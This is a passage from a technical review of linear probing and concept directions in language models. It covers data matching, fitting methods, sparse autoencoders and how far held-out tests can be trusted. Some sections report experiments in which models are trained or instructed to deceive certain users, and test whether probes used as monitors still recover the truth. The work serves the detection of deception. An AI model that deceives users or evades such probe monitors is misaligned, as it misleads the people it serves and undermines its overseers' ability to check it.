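The next step is to make the positive and negative examples similar in everything except the concept. This is easiest when the same context has both a positive and a negative example. In three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies, each prompt comes with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance.

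Most corpora don't contain such pairs. Researchers can instead group passages by topic, length and source, and keep equal numbers of positives and negatives in each group, but this discards data. Reweighting keeps all the data, but the result can be less precise than you would expect from the number of passages. Suppose 450 of 600 positive passages come from a medical forum, but only 60 of 600 negative ones do. To match the sources, each medical negative needs a weight of 7.5 (450/60) and every other negative a weight of 0.28 (150/540). The 60 medical negatives then carry three quarters of the total weight, and the weighted average is about as precise as an average of 105 equally weighted passages. If none of the negative passages come from the forum, reweighting them can't match the sources.

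Surface baselines, classifiers that use only simple features of the text, can reveal differences that remain after matching. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) studied questions at six levels of difficulty and found no significant difference in length between the levels (p = 0.053). This is weak evidence of balance, because the p-value is barely above the usual threshold of 0.05. A classifier based on word frequencies identified the level of 73% of the questions, compared with 16.7% for guessing, so vocabulary differed a lot between levels.

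A probe that beats such a baseline may still depend on the same cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires. On ordinary queries, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached 94.0% accuracy, and a classifier that saw only word counts reached 83.3%. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probe reached 60.5% and the word-count classifier 38.6%. The probe's lead doubled, which suggests that it relied on more than vocabulary. But its accuracy fell by about a third, so it probably relied partly on vocabulary, unless those queries were also harder in other ways.

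### Choosing the tokens to read

The choice of token can create a nuisance feature. In one of Kantamneni's datasets, the task was to distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT, and the probes read only the last token. ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop, and people's texts more often ended with a space. A single feature that responded mainly to punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. Trimming the end of each text would have removed this difference, whereas matching on topic and length would not.

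In a template, researchers can choose a position, such as the final full stop, that plays the same role in every example. In natural text the relevant words can be anywhere. Averaging over all tokens includes them but also dilutes them, since a 20-token threat makes up only 1% of the average in a 2,000-token conversation. A probe can instead learn which tokens to weight. Kantamneni and colleagues tested one of the form

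score = Σₜ aₜ·(v·xₜ)

where xₜ is the activation at token t, v is the concept direction, and the weights aₜ are positive and add up to 1. A second learned vector determines the weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that a new way of combining tokens, called MultiMax, classified long prompts more accurately than probes that average over tokens.

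When the label applies to the whole passage, a probe that can put its weight on any token may rely on an irrelevant one that predicts the label, such as a forum's name in a signature.

### The case for natural text

This work might be worthwhile because natural text covers situations that researchers wouldn't invent. Few people designing a dataset of security questions would include one at the end of several pages of pasted code. Nuisance features also vary more in natural text. Examples built from a template may all share the same odd phrase in the positive class, whereas the phrasing, layout and topic of natural text change from passage to passage. But this variation only helps if it is unrelated to the label. ChatGPT's texts varied widely in content, but could still be identified by the full stop at the end.

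Another argument for natural text is that it resembles what the model learned from. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that the ideal dataset for finding a model's concepts might be its own training data. But even a simple analysis of all that text would take computing time proportional to the original training, and any subset may leave out concepts that the model uses. The paper proposes starting with a small dataset and expanding it towards text that is likely to contain new concepts. Text that resembles the training data may also differ from the text a probe will monitor. For example, a model may learn about danger from novels and news reports, while its users mostly write short messages.

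Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide the most direct evidence that training text shapes linear representations. They studied factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they looked for one linear rule that worked for every subject:

o ≈ W·s + b

Here s is the activation for the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer, and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The matrix W and the vector b are the same for all musicians. To test a rule, they used it to edit the subject's activation and checked whether the model predicted a different object, such as "guitar". They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if this worked more than 90% of the time.

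They then counted how often each subject and object occurred in the same stretch of training text. In OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, relations consistently passed the 90% mark once their pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold did well even early in training. Editing success had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone.

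These results fit the view that models form linear representations of things that appear often in their training data, but they don't show that frequency is the cause. Testing that would require training new models on text with altered frequencies, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive. Three models are also too few to show how the threshold depends on model size. The threshold isn't a strict requirement either, since some relations became linear below it.

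A model can also recall facts correctly even when a linear rule approximates that recall poorly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but editing with the linear rule worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

It is also unclear how far the thresholds apply to concept directions. A rule that maps each musician to an instrument is different from a direction that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, and "danger" has no subject and object whose co-occurrences can be counted. On eight relations based on common sense rather than facts, the correlation with co-occurrence dropped to 0.42, although the counts may be a poor measure of exposure for those relations.

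Merullo and colleagues found the representations using fixed prompts such as "[X] plays the [Y]" rather than natural text, fitting each rule from eight examples. A handful of templates was enough to recover relations that the models had learned from natural text. If anything, this favours templates for simple facts.

### Any one corpus is a narrow slice

The source of natural text can determine what a direction appears to mean. In a BERT experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the same coordinate seemed to represent song meanings, dated events or people taking objects out of bags, depending on which of four corpora the sentences came from.

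To check whether this result was specific to one coordinate, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether the sentences scored highest along some direction or were chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for coordinates and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Across the corpora, each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

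Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The corpora lie in different regions of BERT's activation space, so the highest-scoring sentences in each come from different parts of that space. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction means nothing. People also see patterns that may not be there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per direction, and another reported 1.6.

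They also looked for directions that kept their meaning across corpora. They sorted the sentences into five groups by their value on a coordinate and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. This happened for 23–30% of word-coordinate pairs in any single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some directions do seem to have a consistent meaning, although testing on one corpus would not have distinguished them from the rest.

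This experiment interpreted directions that nobody had fitted to labels, but *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* found a similar problem with labelled examples. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues fitted two vectors in the same image classifier for each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", one using photographs from ADE20k and the other using photographs from Pascal. The vectors worked reasonably well on their own collections, with a mean AUROC above 0.85. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only 0.078, which is nearly perpendicular. Even the two "ceiling" vectors, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.93, had a similarity of only 0.27.

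They suspect that the collections' contents explain the difference. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. However, the low similarity doesn't prove that the classifier has two representations of each concept, because nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same classes, as some truth directions did. Fitting the vectors to two halves of the same collection would show how much of the disagreement arises even without a change of collection.

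Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, so their exact numbers may not apply to recent language models. Whether or not they do, the remedy is to fit a direction on each of several corpora, then check whether the directions are similar and whether each one works on the other corpora.

### Learning features without labels

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to use natural text without labelling it first. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time:

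x ≈ c + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

The vectors dᵢ are the learned directions, c is a constant vector, and the strengths fᵢ, called latents, are nearly all zero for any given token. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept, including concepts that nobody thought to label. They can also train on far more text than people could annotate.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether these latents make better probes. For each of their 113 datasets, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the activations themselves. For a fair comparison, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data, once with the sparse-autoencoder probes among the options and once without.

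With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance on Gemma-2-9B, the main model tested. The probes also did not help on average when examples were few or one class was rare. When the researchers flipped up to half the training labels, ordinary logistic regression did at least as well on average.

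Sparse-autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations, where it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The latent had apparently learned the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

Earlier work had reported a small advantage for sparse-autoencoder probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. Sparse-autoencoder probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also combined information across tokens.

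These probes also needed labels, both to choose the latents and to weight them. Without labels, someone has to work out what a latent means from the texts that activate it, which is the procedure that misled people in the BERT experiment. Descriptions written by a language model can also be wrong. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

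Kantamneni and colleagues found one case where a single latent was more useful than a probe trained on many examples. On the CoLA sentences whose labels the three language models judged wrong, a latent for ungrammatical text matched the models' judgments more often than a logistic regression probe did. The probe had been trained on the disputed labels, whereas the autoencoder learned its latents without them. Features learned without labels may therefore be most useful for checking labels, although the probe also flagged many of the same mistakes.

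## Fitting the direction, and what correlations in the data do to it

After labelling activations, researchers have to choose a method for turning them into a direction. The common methods give nearly the same direction on some datasets and quite different ones on others. Whether they agree depends mostly on what else varies in the data and whether it correlates with the concept.

### Three fitting methods

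Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark used for their interventions, is then

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis also uses the variation within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. If the classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, no other probe classifies more accurately on average.

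Logistic regression starts from the classification errors themselves. It finds the w and b that minimise

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + λ|w|²

where y is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The first term is large for examples on the wrong side of the boundary and almost zero for those far out on the right side, so the difficult examples have the most influence. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would often grow without limit, because a linear probe with 4,096 coordinates can nearly always separate a few hundred examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

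Discriminant analysis has a similar problem. With 4,096 coordinates, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and if there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to its diagonal. The larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the difference of means. A large λ has the same effect on logistic regression when the classes are equal in size. Two studies that use logistic regression with different values of λ can therefore get rather different directions from the same data.

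### Reading a concept and locating it

The direction that best separates two classes can differ from the one along which the concept changes the activations. A probe can become more accurate by putting a negative weight on a coordinate unrelated to the concept, if this cancels noise in a coordinate that is related to it. Similarly, if you weigh letters on a scale whose reading drifts with the temperature, and an empty scale next to it drifts in the same way, subtracting the empty scale's reading gives you a more accurate weight.

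In brain imaging, a filter is the direction that best reads a signal from the measurements, and a pattern is the direction in which the signal moves them. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to concept directions. If the classes are balanced and the concept varies independently of everything else, the pattern is the difference of means and the filter is the discriminant. The two point the same way if, for instance, the activations vary equally in all directions within each class.

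The filter is usually the better choice for detecting a concept, but changing or removing the concept requires the pattern. Fel and colleagues show that deleting the part of each activation along the filter generally leaves information that a new linear probe can recover, while deleting the part along the pattern removes everything about the concept that a linear probe could use.

But this assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else. If formal writing is more common among the positive examples than the negative ones, the difference of means contains formality as well as the concept.

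### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, and that

x = c·e₁ + s·e₂ + noise

where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The concept c is +1 when present and −1 when absent. The nuisance feature s, say formal or informal style, is also +1 or −1. The noise is normal, with a variance of 0.25 on each axis, and independent between the axes. The direction we want is e₁.

Let ρ be the correlation between c and s in the training data, so they match in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the examples. With unlimited data, the difference of means is proportional to (1, ρ). Within a class, the variance is 0.25 on the first axis and 1.25 − ρ² on the second, so the discriminant is proportional to (4, ρ/(1.25 − ρ²)). The test for each direction uses a threshold of zero and data where ρ = 0, so style does not help predict the concept.

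In a carelessly built template, every positive example is formal and every negative one informal, so ρ = 1. Both methods then give the direction (1, 1), which is 45° from e₁. This direction is 99.8% accurate on new items from the same template, because both coordinates indicate the label. On the test data, it is just as accurate when style matches the concept. When style doesn't match, the two contributions cancel and the probe is no better than chance, so its overall accuracy is 75%.

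If s always equals c, nothing in the training data distinguishes e₁ from e₂ or from any mixture of the two, so a better fitting method wouldn't help.

In natural text, style rarely matches the concept perfectly. Suppose ρ = 0.6, so that they match in 80% of passages. The difference of means is now (1, 0.6), which is 31° off and gets about 88% on the test. The discriminant is 10° off and gets 97%. It gives the second axis little weight because the passages where style and concept disagree raise the within-class variance on that axis to 0.89, compared with 0.25 on the first. Logistic regression gives nearly the same direction as the discriminant here.

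Finally, suppose a researcher writes matched pairs and keeps the style the same within each pair. Both methods then give e₁ exactly. Its accuracy is 97.7%, the best any probe can achieve on this test.

| Training data | Method | Angle from e₁ | New items from the same source | Test with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, ρ = 1 | Either | 45° | 99.8% | 75% |
| Natural text, ρ = 0.9 | Difference of means | 42° | 97.6% | 78% |
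| Natural text, ρ = 0.9 | Discriminant | 27° | 98.7% | 90% |
| Natural text, ρ = 0.6 | Difference of means | 31° | 94.8% | 88% |
| Natural text, ρ = 0.6 | Discriminant | 10° | 98.1% | 97% |
| Pairs with the same style | Either | 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The probe trained on the template has the best accuracy on its own kind of data and the worst on the test. Natural text also has a weakness, which shows in the rows for ρ = 0.9. Its advantage over the template comes entirely from passages where style and concept disagree, and only 5% of passages do at that correlation.

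Style helps predict the label in the training corpus, so the discriminant stays slightly off the concept direction even with unlimited data from that corpus. Using a different corpus might remove the remaining error, and so might reweighting the passages until style and concept are uncorrelated.

### Averaging over several templates

Templates also differ from one another. Suppose the style problem is solved, but every template adds a component of its own to the difference of means, at right angles to e₁ and to the components of all other templates. Let this component have a squared length of 2, compared with 1 for the concept. A direction from one template then has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, with e₁. Averaging the directions from k templates gives

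cosine with e₁ = 1/√(1 + 2/k)

This is 0.71 for two templates, 0.91 for ten and 0.98 for fifty. Adding items to a template doesn't change its component, so a million sentences from one template still give 0.58.

The numbers are invented but plausible. In this model, directions from two different templates have a cosine similarity of 1/3. Noël found 0.37 between different wordings of "this is a test", which a squared length of 1.7 instead of 2 would reproduce.

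The averaging works only if the components differ between templates. If half of the squared length is common to all the templates, perhaps because one person wrote them all, the cosine cannot exceed 0.71.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, treat diversity in the data as a problem because it brings irrelevant features into the activations. They rebuild each activation from the sparse-autoencoder latents whose averages differ most between the classes, and then fit the direction. This can remove features that vary at random, but those also average out as the dataset grows. It wouldn't remove style from the careless template, where style differs between the classes exactly as much as the concept does. Their evidence is also thin. They report how often they succeed in changing a model's output on 50 prompts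 per concept, and many of the gains amount to only a few prompts.

### When the noise is correlated

The difference of means did no better than the discriminant in any row of the table, but it can do better if the noise on the two axes is correlated.

Suppose all the training examples have the same style, and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is still e₁. The discriminant is (1, −0.8), which is 39° from e₁ even though nothing is wrong with the data, because it subtracts 0.8 times the second coordinate to cancel the shared noise. On new examples in the same style, the discriminant is 99.96% accurate and the difference of means is 97.7% accurate.

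If style varies in the test data, the discriminant subtracts style as well. Its accuracy drops to 87% with the threshold at zero, while the difference of means stays at 97.7%. The training data contained no sign of this problem, because style never varied there.

A simple way to avoid the problem is to let style vary from pair to pair while keeping it the same within each pair. The second axis then has a large within-class variance, so the discriminant gives it little weight. The discriminant's direction is 9° off and gets 98.4% on the test, better than the difference of means. Varying a nuisance feature independently of the concept is therefore safer than holding it constant, at least for methods that use the covariance.

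### Pattern-based concept vectors

Most of the direct evidence about patterns and filters comes from image classifiers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) inserted concepts into images so they could measure the true direction. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. For each image, they took the true direction to be the activation with the concept minus the activation without it.

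They compared linear classifiers with a pattern-based vector, which they compute as

w = Cov(x, t) / Var(t)

where t is the concept label. With two classes this reduces to the difference of means, but it also works for graded labels, such as how angry a message is on a scale from 1 to 7.

In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image model, the pattern-based vector was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. The support vector machine separated the classes better. Both results fit the theory, but the comparison of directions is almost circular. The true direction was computed by averaging the differences between images with and without the concept, which gives a difference of means, so the pattern-based method was bound to do well.

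The model-correction experiment is better evidence. Pahde and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on the inserted concept as a shortcut, then retrained them with a penalty for sensitivity to the fitted direction. If the direction is right, the classifier should stop using the shortcut. On lesion photographs that all had a timestamp, VGG16's accuracy was 28% before correction, 30–37% after correction with directions from four kinds of linear classifier, and 69% with the pattern-based vector. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 82% to 80%.

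The pattern-based vector had a large advantage over logistic regression on some networks, but the advantage mostly disappeared on a vision transformer, whose architecture is the closest of those tested to a language model's. With timestamps, the pattern-based vector gave 73% and logistic regression 72%, and with brightness they gave 61% and 62%.

In a similar test, Fel and colleagues trained image models to classify birds without relying on the background, trying a range of directions between the filter and the pattern. Results improved steadily as the direction moved towards the pattern. But they estimated the background's direction from photographs of the same birds on land and on water, so the other factors were already controlled. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work, and the difference of means did worst at this in the worked example.

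### How much the method matters in language models

In language models, the methods sometimes agree so closely that the choice makes little difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between logistic regression and difference-of-means directions, averaged over layers. For compassion, it was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37°.

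The paper attributes this to greater overlap between honest and dishonest examples in Qwen, which leads logistic regression to turn the boundary to reduce errors. It suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases, and that may be right for detection on similar data. But in the example with correlated noise, the discriminant was 39° off and still classified almost perfectly until style started to vary, so better separation in training isn't enough to recommend a direction for other uses.

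In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) compared the methods on a harder task. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems that mentioned Bob, for example, the models learned to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. The study used 12 datasets and eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

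They trained probes for correctness on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is always the answer the model is about to give, and because of this perfect correlation a probe could learn either one. In Bob's prompts, the two often differ.

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the share of a performance gap that it recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

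The floor, the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, averaged 0.53. The ceiling, the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, averaged 0.87. The table shows four of the datasets and the overall average.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Sentiment of reviews | Does one sentence imply another? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
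| Difference of means | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Logistic regression and the difference of means have practically equal averages, but their results differ widely on individual datasets. The difference of means did better on all five arithmetic datasets, although by only 0.01 on multiplication. Logistic regression did better on reviews, sentence pairs and science questions. Two results count against the general conclusion that the difference of means suits clean templates and classifiers suit text written by people, as in the worked example. Logistic regression also did better on a templated question about which hemisphere a city is in, and discriminant analysis, which should share logistic regression's advantage, did worse than the difference of means on reviews.

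The probe's input mattered more than the fitting method. When Mallen and colleagues appended the true and the false answer to each prompt and gave logistic regression both activations, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.75.

The results also depended on the layer. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the correct answer when the model was about to give Bob's wrong one, but in later layers they were less predictable and sometimes tracked the output. A perfectly correlated nuisance feature evidently does less harm in layers where it isn't yet easy to read. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC, on the kind of data it was trained on, is at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's.

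They also tried replacing the single template for each dataset with a mixture of at least ten. In Mistral 7B, logistic regression improved from 0.63 to 0.70 and the difference of means stayed at 0.74. This comparison doesn't properly test the averaging argument, since the test prompts changed to the mixture too. Two methods that fit a direction without labels dropped from 0.67 and 0.59 to nearly zero. Without labels, a method can't distinguish differences in the concept from differences in wording.

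### AxBench and its generated test text

The largest comparison is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. It covers 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. These are the average AUROCs for detecting the concepts in held-out text:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
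| Linear probe with a logistic loss | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and produce the concept | 0.938 |
| Word counts only | 0.914 |
| A single sparse-autoencoder latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The differences between the top three methods are not statistically significant, and their order changes with the layer. In layer 31 of the larger model, the linear probe reached 0.942 and the difference of means reached 0.921.

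The word-count classifier comes within 0.03 of the best method, and the way Wu and colleagues built the training data helps explain why. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write replies that included the concept, and used Gemma's ordinary replies as negatives. Which model wrote a reply therefore predicts its label perfectly, like style in the careless template. Subject matter also partly predicts the label, because the positive examples answer prompts from the concept's own genre (text, code or maths), while the negatives answer prompts from all three.

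The test data comes from the same process, improved by adding difficult negatives in which GPT-4o-mini uses a related word in another sense. A probe that merely recognised GPT-4o-mini's writing would wrongly give these negatives high scores, but it would still do well on the rest.

This makes the tie between the methods hard to interpret. In the worked example, the difference of means and the discriminant are identical when a nuisance feature matches the label perfectly, and differ only when there are exceptions. In AxBench's training data, authorship matches the label without exception, so the data can't show which method would work better on the partial correlations of natural text.

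Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that only about 1% of the test examples were positive, as might be the case in real use. They measured F1, which falls both when a probe misses positives and when it flags negatives. In layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means, from 0.91 to 0.68 for the linear probe and from 0.88 to 0.53 for word counts. Directions from the activations therefore seem to contain something that vocabulary doesn't, and the balanced test understated the gap. The difference of means was also much better than the linear probe at steering the models' output, although the two tied in detection.

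## What held-out tests can establish

Researchers usually cite a high score on held-out examples as evidence that they have found a concept direction. The strength of that evidence depends on how the held-out examples differ from the training data. For example, the probe fitted to the careless template was almost perfect on new items from that template but much less accurate when style no longer matched the concept.

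### The argument from a successful test

A held-out test works like an existence proof. To prove that there is a prime number between 90 and 100, you only need to produce 97. Similarly, to prove that a linear probe can read a concept from a model's activations, researchers only need to produce one direction that works. The argument has three premises:

1. The researchers fixed the direction before the test, including its sign, the layer and the token.
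2. No nuisance feature that the probe could use predicts the label in the same way in the training data and the test data.
3. The direction scores higher than a direction without information about the concept would.

If all three hold, the concept is linearly readable at that layer, for the kinds of text in the test.

Fixing the direction in advance mostly takes discipline. Excluding shared nuisance features is much harder, because researchers can check only for the ones they think of. Chance is also often the wrong baseline, since a direction that captures only a nuisance feature can score far above 0.5.

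### Fixing the direction in advance

Many studies fit a probe at every layer and report the best one. If they choose it by its test score, luck inflates that score. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains the concept, and the test has 50 positive and 50 negative items. Each layer's AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the layers' scores were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller.

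Choosing a layer by its accuracy on the test data can inflate the reported result, though sometimes only slightly. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and compared the best layer's accuracy with that of a layer chosen on other data. The average difference was between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task. The effect was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models trained on brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the peak by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because it was chosen on the test data.

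In nested cross-validation, researchers set aside a test set, choose the layer by cross-validation on the remaining data, and then score the probe on the test set, so the test data doesn't influence the choice of layer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeats this over 50 random splits. If the data consists of matched pairs, both members of a pair should go into the same fold, as they do in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Otherwise the probe may score well because a test example resembles its partner in the training data.

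### When two labels agree on every training example

The premise about nuisance features fails completely if another label matches the concept throughout the training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. It answers with one of two letters, and which letter stands for which value changes from trial to trial, so a probe can't find the bit by detecting which letter the model is about to write.

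If the secret bit is 1, the labels are:

| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the model should give | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, a probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer have identical training labels, so they are the same probe. It can score perfectly on new ally trials without anyone knowing which of the two it detects. On rival trials the labels are opposites, so for this probe

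AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained some models with rewards for playing the game well and simply instructed others to deceive rivals. The table gives the final-layer AUROC for the true bit on held-out rival trials.

| Model | Training or instruction | Rivals deceived | Probe fitted to ally trials | Probe fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
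| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the true bit was still linearly readable from the activations that gave Gemma's 0.006, so that result does not show that Gemma had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. Mistral had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, and its ally probe did track the truth. The ally labels fit both readings equally well, so a probe has to be tested on rival trials to find out which one it follows there.

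The probes fitted to both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples (700 rather than 350), and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. However, adding more ally trials could not have separated the two labels. A more serious limitation is that the prompt includes the bit, so a probe may just be detecting a copy of it.

To test this, Jayabahu had an instructed Gemma model work out the bit from a rule such as "1 if P is holding fewer than Q". The probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000. A stated bit, by contrast, was readable by layer 4. This is good evidence against simple copying, although the model deceived rivals on only 54.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on only 73.3%.

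Alice's prompts in the study by Mallen and colleagues had the same ambiguity, which can also occur in natural text. If every passage that a corpus labels true comes from a reference book, a probe trained to detect truth might instead detect reference-book text, and testing it on more passages from the same corpus would not reveal the problem.

### Ranking the held-out tests

The table orders the common tests roughly from weakest to strongest.

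| Test items | What a high score rules out | What could still explain the score |
|---|---|---|
| New items from the same template or corpus | Memorised examples | Recurring words, wording, source |
| New entities or words | A memorised label for each word | The template's wording |
| New templates | Cues specific to the training templates | Cues that all the templates share |
| New corpora | Features specific to the training source | Cues common to both sources |
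| Items with a nuisance feature reversed | Reliance mainly on that feature | Features that nobody reversed |

Random splits are often a weaker test than they seem, because related items end up in both the training and test sets. Jayabahu fitted probes to detect whether the prompt contained an instruction to deceive, then checked whether the same direction distinguished trials where the model obeyed the instruction from trials where it didn't. The AUROC at the final layer was 0.736 when the training data included other versions of the test games, but 0.365 when Jayabahu held out whole games and wordings of the instruction. Part of the drop may be because the stricter split also left fewer examples and wordings for training.

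New templates help only if they lack the cues of the old ones. Jayabahu had five wordings of the honest and deceptive instructions. Four contrasted words such as "truth" and "falsehood" or "correct" and "wrong". The fifth deliberately used no negation and only specified which value to report. Jayabahu fitted a probe to each wording alone and tested it on each of the others, which gives 20 combinations. At layer 8 of Gemma-2-9B, the AUROCs were:

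| Fitted to | Tested on | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four contrasting wordings | Another of the four | 0.801 or higher | 0.948 |
| One of the four contrasting wordings | The fifth wording | 0.409–0.564 | 0.497 |
| The fifth wording | One of the four | 0.053–0.721 | 0.463 |

Jayabahu had predicted that the four wordings would transfer to one another but not to the fifth. The likely explanation is that the layer-8 probes detected the contrasting words. Probes in deeper layers found something more general, and by layer 24 the lowest of the 20 scores was 0.699. The fifth wording was also the hardest to transfer to in Llama-3.1-8B at every depth measured.

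Averaging over wordings would have hidden this failure. When Jayabahu fitted probes to four wordings at a time, the five held-out scores at layer 8 were 1.000, 1.000, 0.969, 1.000 and 0.404. Their average is 0.87, which looks like decent transfer, but only the wording that scored 0.404 lacked the shared cue. A single well-chosen template can therefore be a better test than several similar ones.

A new corpus changes many nuisance features at once, including some that researchers haven't thought of. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) fitted probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays, and the probes did not generalise to other collections. But a change of corpus can also change what the label means, because two groups of examiners may grade by different standards. A particular cue may also stay the same, as when positive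 examples are longer in both corpora.

Reversing a nuisance feature is more informative, because a probe that relies on it should fall below chance. Jayabahu fitted one probe only to games with a "greater than" rule. From layer 8 onward, it scored 1.000 on new games with that rule. On games with the opposite rule, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, so at those layers it had learned which of the two quantities was larger rather than the value of the bit. At layer 28 it scored 0.939 on the reversed games, which is another case of a deeper layer giving a more general direction.

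Reversal tests only the features that researchers reverse, so it complements a new corpus and can't replace it.

### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

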